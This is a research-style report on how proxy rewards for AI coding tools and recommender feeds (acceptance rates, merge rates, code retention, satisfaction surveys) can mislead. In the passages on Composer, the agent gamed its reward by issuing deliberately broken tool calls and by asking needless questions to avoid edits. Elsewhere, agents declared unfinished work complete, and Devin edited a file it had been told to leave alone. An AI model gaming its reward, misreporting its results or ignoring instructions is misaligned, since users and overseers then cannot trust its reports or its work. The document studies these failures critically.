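The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes a suggestion above that point and otherwise shows nothing. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% would reward an acceptance with 0.60 and penalise a rejection by 0.40.

Maximising the bare acceptance rate leads to different behaviour. Suppose a programmer pauses 100 times. The best available suggestion has a 95% chance of acceptance at 10 of the pauses, 60% at 20, 30% at 30, and 10% at the remaining 40.

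| Suggestions the model makes | Number shown | Expected acceptances | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a 95% chance | 10 | 9.5 | 95% | 7.0 |
| Those with at least a 60% chance | 30 | 21.5 | 72% | 14.0 |
| Those with at least a 30% chance | 60 | 30.5 | 51% | 15.5 |
| All | 100 | 34.5 | 35% | 9.5 |

The acceptance rate is highest when the model offers only its safest suggestions, which may be little more than closing brackets. Any further suggestion lowers the rate, even one that the programmer would probably want. Cursor's reward encourages the model to make such suggestions, but also discourages it from adding them indefinitely.

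The simple version would still reward the model twice for a suggestion it had split in two. Cursor says its actual reward is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code. A single threshold also ignores that some suggestions take longer to check than others, and Cursor presents 25% as an illustration, not as a figure based on measured checking times.

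The training method needs data from the version it is adjusting, because older records show how programmers reacted to a different model's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day, and each release takes one and a half to two hours, including collecting the responses. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 releases of a comparable feature, Copilot's next edit suggestions. Cursor's figures together suggest that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, if programmers worked as much as before.

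| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Of these releases, April had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. The other three mainly removed suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That is a benefit, and GitHub made its May release offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained of too many. But none of these figures measure whether programmers finished their work sooner or kept the code.

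### Training Composer on users' responses

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. It runs its standard tests on each version before release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could itself have pleased users.

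Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer raised its reward without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failure. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the agent has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.4. A discarded example is not scored, so the agent does better by issuing a broken call. Tab's reward for making no suggestion works in the same way, but there the designers wanted the model to hold back. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

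In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave it no incentive to stop asking, and left unchanged, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. It has not published the new formula.

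The company argues that live training makes such exploits harder to sustain, because real users want to get something done and will complain, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. This is persuasive for exploits that leave work undone, as both of these did, but less so for behaviour that users like at the time. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, so a fault that surfaces a month later would not affect the reward, and neither would flattery that nobody objects to.

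### How well acceptance predicts faster work

The strongest argument for rewarding accepted suggestions is that they give a company millions of quick judgements from people who understand the task. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these judgements predict faster work. The researchers gave 243 programmers short coding tasks and assigned them, almost entirely at random, to different assistants or to none. Those without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

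| Model | Acceptance rate (autocomplete) | Change in time per task (autocomplete and chat combined) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |

GPT-3.5 came first on both measures. Programmers accepted the larger CodeLlama model's suggestions least often, even though it seemed to save them much more time than the smaller one. With only about 30 people per group, neither the gap between 5% and 9% acceptance nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant. The models are also long out of date, and most participants were students. Still, the acceptance rate did not rank the models reliably. Checking whether accepted code was still there after 15 to 60 seconds worked better, ranking GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama above the smaller one.

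Developers also differ in how readily they accept suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted more in the past. Comparing two companies' published acceptance rates does not control for these habits, as an A/B test does.

### Counting the code that stays

In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledged that Copilot's original focus on maximising acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for the number of characters accepted and retained, which a new model raised by 20%. Padding a suggestion might increase this count, although splitting it into shorter ones would not. An early version of the model over-optimised for length and added too many comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

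Retention figures vary widely with the method. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) reanalysed the RealHumanEval logs. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 accepted suggestions in the everyday work of 1,141 developers for *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents.

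| Study | Code and point of measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Copilot suggestions, 10 minutes after acceptance | 46% unchanged, 76% mostly unchanged |
| Davalos and Zhang | Accepted suggestions, at the end of a short lab task | 14% intact, 62% discarded |
| Liang and colleagues | Accepted suggestions, within 15 minutes | 31% abandoned |
| Baumann and colleagues | Agents' code, when the user commits (saves) changes to the project | 59% survives |

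These figures show that a large share of accepted code soon disappears, but they do not show a trend, because the tools, tasks and definitions all differ. Liang and colleagues found that developers tended either to keep a suggestion almost whole or to delete it, so early deletion is a fairly clear sign that the suggestion did not fit. However, their dataset consists of edits, so it may under-represent suggestions that nobody edited again.

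Over weeks or months, retention becomes harder to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that coding agents and people had added to 215 projects, and found that the agents' lines survived unmodified for at least as long as the human ones. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether the agents' code would be changed than the code itself was. Long-term survival may therefore depend more on where code sits than on how good it is, and an agent rewarded for survival could do well by adding code to files that nobody maintains.

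*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that the same code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers track and weight the lines. Results also vary between projects. In one project, developers later modified 17% of the lines written by AI under human supervision and 93% of the human lines, while in another they modified 73% of the supervised AI lines and 1% of the human lines.

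In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor compares versions in A/B tests using a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to look for signs of satisfaction in users' replies. The agent probably succeeded if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably failed if they paste in an error message.

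Both signals depend on somebody looking at the result, and programmers increasingly skip that step. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual check rose in 2026 from 10% to around 40%. Unread code can stay in a project because nobody has noticed its flaws. Baumann and colleagues found that agents' code introduced more security vulnerabilities than human code. Until someone discovers a vulnerability, a retention measure counts the lines that contain it as a success.

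## Coding agents and merged pull requests

A coding agent can take a bug report, edit several files, run the project's tests and open a pull request. The first person to read the code closely may be the maintainer who decides whether to merge it. The *merge rate* is the share of pull requests that maintainers merge. It looks like a better measure than the acceptance rate for single suggestions, because a merge is a decision about a finished piece of work.

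Researchers have tested two assumptions that people tend to make when they quote these figures: that code is good enough to merge if it passes its tests, and that merged code is what the project needed.

### From passing tests to a merge

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives the problem report and the code, and an automated grader runs tests on its solution. A score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the agent could handle 60% of such problems in practice.

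In March 2026 METR published a study of whether maintainers would agree. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, much as they normally would, and decided whether they would merge it. METR also included 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each solution.

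The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, for example, the model scores 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

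Maintainers refused some changes because of code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They refused others because the change broke something else, or passed the tests without solving the problem. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more solutions that passed the tests but did not work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

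METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. They may also have recognised some of the human solutions, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger. With only 47 human solutions, the baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars do not include. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

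In the baseline, maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, although on average they rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Whether a decent change gets merged evidently depends partly on who reviews it.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better. Some evidence suggests that newer models still write incorrect code that passes the available tests. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models long programming tasks with some public tests and a larger set of hidden ones. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Floating elements had 2 public tests and 22 hidden ones. Across all nine models, agents declared the work complete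 and mentioned no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed. An automated grader made these judgements, so they do not show how many of the newer models' changes a maintainer would merge.

### Merge rates by agent

Merge rates for the same agent vary widely between studies of real pull requests. An early study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers had made in the same projects without Claude Code.

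Most later studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed 9,428 pull requests in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, used a November 2025 copy of the dataset with 33,596 pull requests from projects in any language with at least 100 GitHub stars. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, required at least 500 stars and kept only the 9,799 closed pull requests on which a human had commented.

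| Agent | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Nachuma and Zibran | Peralta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 90% | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 76% | not given | 61% |
| GitHub Copilot | 69% | 43% | 59% |
| Cursor | 54% | not given | 71% |
| Devin | 38% | 54% | 54% |
| All five | 77% | 71.5% | 63% |

(The first and last columns are calculated from the papers' counts. The middle column counts pull requests that were still open as unmerged, which lowers Copilot's rate in particular.)

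Cursor comes fourth of five in the first column and narrowly first in the last. A company could truthfully advertise either figure.

An agent's merge rate also depends on which projects people use it in. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for some projects merging pull requests more readily than others. Codex's raw merge rate was 14 percentage points higher than Claude Code's. In the model, Claude Code did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of Codex's lead therefore probably comes from the projects it is used in. The raw and modelled results aren't exactly comparable, because the model left out projects with only one pull request from an agent.

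### How the mix of tasks changes the rate

Agents also get different kinds of work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted the pull requests by topic and found that documentation was the most common, while dependency updates and tests were also frequent. Documentation, dependency updates and changes to build scripts usually had merge rates above 80%. Rates for new functions were mostly between 60% and 80%, and changes that connected a project to a language model were merged less often. These gaps narrowed towards the end of each project's period of agent use.

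In a hypothetical comparison, two agents each open 100 pull requests, but agent A mostly gets documentation tasks and agent B mostly gets new features.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 72 of 80 merged (90%) | 19 of 20 merged (95%) |
| New features | 10 of 20 merged (50%) | 48 of 80 merged (60%) |
| Overall | 82 of 100 merged (82%) | 67 of 100 merged (67%) |

Agent B has a higher merge rate than agent A on both kinds of task, yet its overall rate is 15 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each agent's work were split evenly between the two kinds of task, A's merge rate would be 70% and B's 77.5%.

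The overall acceptance rate would also be a poor target. Agent A could raise its rate from 82% to 90% by no longer attempting features, but the project would lose ten features its maintainers wanted. Cursor's Composer did something similar when it asked questions to avoid risky edits.

### Merges that say little about quality

The person who submits a pull request often merges it too, so a merge doesn't always mean that a second person has checked the work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. Many of these submitters are presumably the developers who gave the agent the task, since several of the tools work from a developer's own account. Those developers may well have read the code carefully, but the merge then records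 that the person who asked for the change was content with it, which is closer to accepting an autocomplete suggestion than to an independent review.

Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests that each had at least one human comment. In 79% of them, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. They found such signs in only 2 of 167 pull requests from Codex, compared with 29 of 49 from Copilot. A quick merge may mean that the change was good or that nobody looked hard at it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the record.

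Projects seem to have become less likely to merge agents' pull requests without any review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share merged this way fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human figure of about 14%. Projects that did skip reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of tests saves time, but maintainers rely on those tests to judge later changes, so a weak test can let through faults that nobody connects with it.

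A recorded review may not involve a person. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which bot reviewers commented more often on agents' pull requests than on human ones.

### Refusals that say little about quality

Projects often reject pull requests for reasons other than the code. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected pull requests. In 35.7% they found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% failed for workflow reasons, because they duplicated other work, had been overtaken by a newer change, or were only trial runs. The remaining 33.1% had no usable explanation.

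Devin and Codex appear to have failed about equally often, despite a 17-point difference in merge rate. In the full set of 9,799 pull requests, projects rejected 46% of Devin's and 29% of Codex's. In the sample, 24% of Devin's rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. An estimated 11% of Devin's pull requests (0.46 × 0.24) and 14% of Codex's (0.29 × 0.48) were therefore clear failures. If every unexplained rejection were also a failure, the rates would be about 25% for Devin and 24% for Codex.

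Explanations were even rarer in a study by Watanabe and colleagues, where 64% of 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests had no comment saying why. The most common stated reason, at 12%, was that the team had chosen another solution. Developers had opened a further 5% only to trigger automated checks. Technical faults accounted for just over 4%.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites one study that found more faults, with functional failures the main problem among rejected pull requests that had review comments. The difference may come from including only pull requests with comments, because reviewers are more likely to comment when they have found something wrong and can close a duplicate without commenting.

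Some rejections do show that the agent lacked context. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, 30 of which had not been merged. Of those 30, ten had run into a disagreement about design, seven were incomplete, and only two had incorrect code or failing checks. Watanabe and colleagues describe a change to Mattermost, a messaging platform, that was technically correct but did not address the bottlenecks slowing the software down. The project did not need the change, whether or not it passed tests.

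A refused pull request can also contain useful work, which the merge rate does not count. One developer closed a Codex pull request to the Kiln project after about five weeks because it was still unfinished, though they said that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot".

### The cost of reviewing

Every pull request takes a maintainer's time, whether or not it is merged. Xia and Miller (2026) argue in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that writing and reviewing code used to limit each other, because both depended on how fast people could understand it. Agents have removed the limit on writing, but reviewing still depends on human comprehension.

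A simple calculation shows why a high merge rate may not be enough. Suppose a maintainer needs R minutes to review a pull request and would need W minutes to write the same change by hand. If m is the merge rate, each pull request costs R minutes and saves mW minutes on average, so agents' pull requests save time only if:

m > R / W

If a pull request took 30 minutes to review and the change would take 40 minutes to write (both figures are invented), a project would save time only if it merged more than 75% of agents' pull requests. At 71.5%, the overall rate that Nachuma and Zibran found, 100 pull requests would take 3,000 minutes to review and save 2,860 minutes of writing. If each merged change also needed five minutes of repairs later, the threshold would rise to 30/35, or 86%. For a change that takes a day to write and an hour to review, a merge rate of 20% would be enough. The person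 who submits the pull request spends no time reviewing it and can keep sending more.

Agents' pull requests take only moderately more review on average. In a balanced sample of merged pull requests, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted a mean of 2.24 comments on agents' pull requests and 1.54 on human ones. The median was one for both, so a small number of difficult cases account for most of the difference. In one of them, a maintainer of the *instructor* project told Devin not to edit a certain file. Devin still changed the file in its next version, and the maintainer wrote, "you still edited the file, just revert the whole thing". The project eventually merged the pull request, so it counts as a success.

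In Yoshioka and colleagues' analysis, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents' pull requests. This may be because reviewers discuss people's work out of interest, but more often discuss agents' work because something needs correcting.

Some maintainers have begun to limit what they will review. Watanabe and colleagues report two examples. A large Claude Code pull request to SolveSpace, a computer-aided design program, closed with the comment that smaller ones would "make reviews more manageable". Reviewers at MaiBot cited the project's written policy in turning down a large-scale change whose benefit did not justify including it. Other projects ban AI-written pull requests altogether, and Yoshioka and colleagues point out that the AIDev dataset therefore excludes them. Published merge rates thus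 describe only projects willing to consider such work.

### What happens after the merge

The most direct evidence about a project's needs comes later, when people use the code and have to change it. Xia and Miller followed code by agents and humans in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They checked whether later changes altered or removed each added line, and classified the reasons for those changes.

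Overall, agents' lines were about as likely to be changed as human lines. The estimated rate was 11% higher, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 45% higher. But the rate of corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agents' lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. An automated scanner also flagged serious security weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agents' code. Such scanners raise false alarms, but there is no obvious reason they would raise more for agents' code.

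The 49% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. In another study, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged pull requests introduced bugs about as often as human ones, or slightly less often. They compared 2,275 pull requests by agents with the same number by humans, and traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. The two studies covered different projects and used different measures. Xia and Miller counted lines, which gave large changes more weight, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted pull requests that had introduced at least one bug.

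The result also depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues searched for words such as "fix" and "fail", and Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on other data and again found no significant overall difference. Whether agents' code needed more corrective work depended on the classification method. In a test against human labels, language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse.

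A third approach is to look for follow-up repairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites a study of 218 projects in which the odds of a pull request needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. *Will It Survive?* reports that such fixes followed only 3.68% of agents' pull requests. The agent that wrote the original pull request also made about 70% of these fixes. If the fixes work, this saves maintainers from writing them, but someone still has to review them.

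A *revert*, in which a project undoes a change completely, can be a sign of failure, but a project may also undo a change during a redesign. Nachuma and Zibran therefore decided against using reverts as a main measure. Reverts are also too rare to allow a precise comparison. Xia and Miller estimated a 42% higher rate for agents' code, with a margin of error from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high.

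Review seems to affect later maintenance. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged unreviewed was associated with about 6% more changes to agents' code relative to human code. This is a correlation, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Still, it suggests that a project that skips reviews to merge more pull requests now may spend more time on repairs later.

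Part of that work falls to people who did not ask for the code. In Xia and Miller's study, humans made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. When agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code, a human's contribution the following month had about 9% higher odds of being corrective.

### Building on their own code

A merged change also has to support later changes. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same codebase. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Each step builds on the code the agent wrote in earlier steps, and most steps include tests that earlier features still work.

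The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its runs without a failed step. On 38 of the 69 tasks, none of the nine models ever completed a run. A typical task has eight steps, so if steps passed or failed independently, a model with a 56.8% pass rate would complete about 1% of its runs (0.568 to the power of 8). Claude Opus 5.5 did much better because successes cluster. Across all models, a step passed 70% of the time after a success and 14% of the time after a failure.

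One explanation is that bad code makes the next step harder. Another is that some tasks are too difficult for a given model from start to finish. Zeng and colleagues cannot separate the two, because they did not run a version in which every step begins from correct code. Either way, scores for individual changes are much higher than scores for the whole project. A merge rate scores individual changes, although in a real project a maintainer could correct bad code before the agent built on it.

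### How companies use the merge rate

Xia and Miller list merged pull requests, lines of code and the share of code that AI writes among the measures that have come back into fashion with AI tools. They consider these weak proxies for the quality of what a project ships, and say that companies use them to justify adopting the tools. Researchers also use merge rates, mainly to compare agents.

None of these studies identifies a developer that trains an agent on merges. The rewards Cursor has described for Composer come from users' responses, which arrive within about an hour. A merge may take days and, as the refusals show, often depends on something other than the code. The merge rate's only known uses are therefore in evaluation and marketing, though a company that used it to choose between versions of an agent would still be optimising for it.

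The correlations in Nachuma and Zibran's data suggest what an agent might learn if a developer trained it on merges. Smaller changes and pull requests that attracted a reviewer were more likely to be merged. Adding tests made no significant difference once they accounted for the other factors. Such an agent would have a reason to keep its changes small, which reviewers would often welcome, but little reason to write the tests that a project needs later. The reward could also drift without any change in the agent, because maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. METR raises this possibility about its own use of maintainers as judges.

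## Corrections that have been tried

Stopping training early limits the damage from a faulty proxy but adds no information about what users need. Similarly, when X gave extra weight to friends' posts, it still counted replies. Other corrections add a new signal, such as a survey answer or the state of a program a month later, but that signal also becomes a proxy once a company trains on it. Designers therefore need evidence that a correction helped, and they need to know how a system could raise the new score without benefiting anyone.

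### Asking viewers whether they are satisfied

The most direct new signal comes from asking users whether they are satisfied. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describe a ranking system that learns from users' answers. Under some videos, the app asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The question appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

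The app shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time. A million views produce 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers, alongside a million records of how long people watched. The answers would have little effect on a model trained on all this data together.

Li and colleagues attached a small add-on to the main model and trained it on the answers. The main model processes its inputs with large tables of adjustable numbers, while the add-on uses two much thinner tables. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million entries, but an add-on made from 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 tables has only 16,000, so a few answers can make a difference to it. The answers also train a separate network that predicts satisfaction, while viewing records train the main model. Each side uses the other's output, but training one does not change the other's numbers.

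A further step carries the lesson over to the main model. It uses pairs of videos, one that a viewer marked as satisfying and one marked as unsatisfying. Let m₁ and m₂ be the main model's scores for the two, and s₁ and s₂ the satisfaction network's. Training then reduces this penalty, or loss, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(m₁/s₁) − log(m₂/s₂)])

Suppose the satisfaction network scores the videos 0.6 and 0.3, but the main model scores them 0.4 and 0.5 because people watch the second for longer. The loss is 0.740. If the main model changes its scores to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.693, and at 0.6 and 0.1 it is 0.640. The main model still has to predict viewing behaviour, so its final scores are a compromise, and the company decides how much satisfaction and viewing behaviour each count.

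Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two settings on its platform, using 5.1% of the traffic.

| Change compared with the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

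Satisfaction and viewing rose together, so the test does not show what the company would have done if satisfied viewers had watched less. The evidence that satisfaction rose is also partly circular, because the test measured it with the same question the system had trained on. A different question, or the same one asked the next day, would have been a more independent check.

Li and colleagues defend the questionnaire by showing that people engaged more than usual with videos they marked as satisfying and less than usual with the others. This suggests that viewers answered sincerely. But answers that always matched behaviour would add no new information, so the most informative answers are the exceptions, as when somebody watches a video to the end and then taps "Dissatisfied".

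The few people who answer may also differ from everyone else. Suppose the app shows the question to 1,000 viewers, 700 of whom liked the video. If 1% of the contented viewers and 3% of the annoyed ones respond, the company receives seven good answers and nine bad ones, and satisfaction appears to be 44% when it is 70%. Chai's star ratings, most of which were the maximum, may instead have overstated satisfaction. A standard remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who are less likely to respond. Here, each good answer would stand for 100 viewers and each bad one for 33, which recovers the true split. But the company would need to know how response rates differ between contented and annoyed viewers. In practice it estimates the rates from facts it already has, such as past use. The correction fails if annoyed viewers respond more often than contented ones with the same habits, and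 most people who swipe away within seconds never see the question.

A system could also raise this score without serving viewers better. The question is about a single video, and a viewer can be satisfied with each of forty clips and still regret staying up until 2 a.m. to watch them. The company could also improve its figures just by asking the question when viewers are likely to rate the video higher, such as straight after a punchline.

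### Ranking by stated values

A person's values change more slowly than their reaction to a clip, and a user can state them once for the whole feed. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Its scores differed from the average of several human ratings by 0.95 points, while a single human rater's differed by 1.07.

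Users give each value a weight from −1 to 1. To score a post, each weight is multiplied by how strongly the post expresses that value, and the results are added. If a user sets caring to 1 and dominance to −1, a post that rates 5 for caring and 2 for dominance scores 3.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, then filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and picked the one that contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Posts about protecting nature were easy to spot, but participants did no better than chance with respect (avoiding upsetting others).

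In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved several. The rate fell little further when people moved even more sliders. Among the 47 people who could move all 19, the settings tended to match the values they had reported in the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39.

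The experiments show that people can steer a feed in a direction they recognise, but not that they are happier with it. Participants used the system for one session, and nobody measured whether they enjoyed the new feed, came back to it or felt better for it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06, where 1 means identical) and conclude that X's ranking does not reflect what users want to see. The low correlation is not enough to support that conclusion, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero.

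Ranking by values favours posts that express values, whether or not anyone acts on them. In the experiment, the re-ranked feeds expressed more of all the values on average, because posts that expressed little of any value moved down. A friend's holiday photograph could easily rank below a stranger's post about kindness, and people who knew the formula would have a reason to write more posts like the stranger's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also worry that people may filter out every opposing view, and they suggest limiting how far each user can move a value away from the average.

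Even without gaming, people's stated values may describe who they hope to be. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied this in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones.

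The researchers interviewed 20 people aged 18 to 24, after screening out four who showed no such gap, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common the gap is. Each interviewee chose one of three fictional users and arranged a feed for that user from 15 posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put trustworthy sources near the top. They also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, whereas the stated-preference test on Twitter favoured users' own side. But people may choose a healthier feed for a fictional user than they would for themselves.

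Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so deliberately, thinking like a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. A slider marked "trustworthy" might have helped them more than choosing the posts themselves, but only if the system rated sources accurately.

### Combining signals and separating them

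Averaging several signals, each with its own flaws, reduces random error, but the average is still a single number to maximise. For example, a company might score code changes with weights of 40% for tests, 30% for style and 30% for a language model's rating.

| | Tests | Style | Model's rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 100 | 70 | 70 | 82.0 |
| Change B | 80 | 100 | 95 | 90.5 |

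Change B breaks a working feature but still wins because it is neater. An agent trained on this score would learn which failures it can make up for with points elsewhere. The company could instead reject any change that fails a test, whatever its other scores, but an unreliable test would then block good work.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a scoring flaw in CodeProbe, Jarmak's tool for evaluating agents. CodeProbe's tasks include finding the relevant parts of a codebase. For one day, its scoring included a reward based on *recall*, the share of relevant material that the agent returns, so an agent could have earned a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository. Jarmak noticed the flaw and withdrew the reward the next day, and does not report that any agent exploited it.

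The replacement, F1, combines recall with *precision*, the share of the returned material that is relevant:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 files out of 1,000 are relevant, returning all 1,000 gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, so F1 is 0.02. An agent that returns 12 files, nine of them relevant, has an F1 of 0.82.

F1 removes the old exploit but gives agents a milder incentive to leave files out. Adding a thirteenth file raises the second agent's expected score only if the file has more than a 41% chance of being relevant, but a programmer might well want to see a file with a 35% chance of containing the bug. Jarmak likewise warns that agents can still game the new measure, for instance by retrieving less.

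Jarmak argues that checks are more useful when different people control them or they happen at different times. Three language models trained on similar data may all reward the same bad habit. The user signals OpenAI relied on before its April 2025 launch overlapped in a similar way. Jarmak's own review system takes its rules from the existing version of the project, so a proposed change cannot weaken the rules used to judge it. A company can also let people who do not ship the agent set the pass mark, since they gain less from lowering it.

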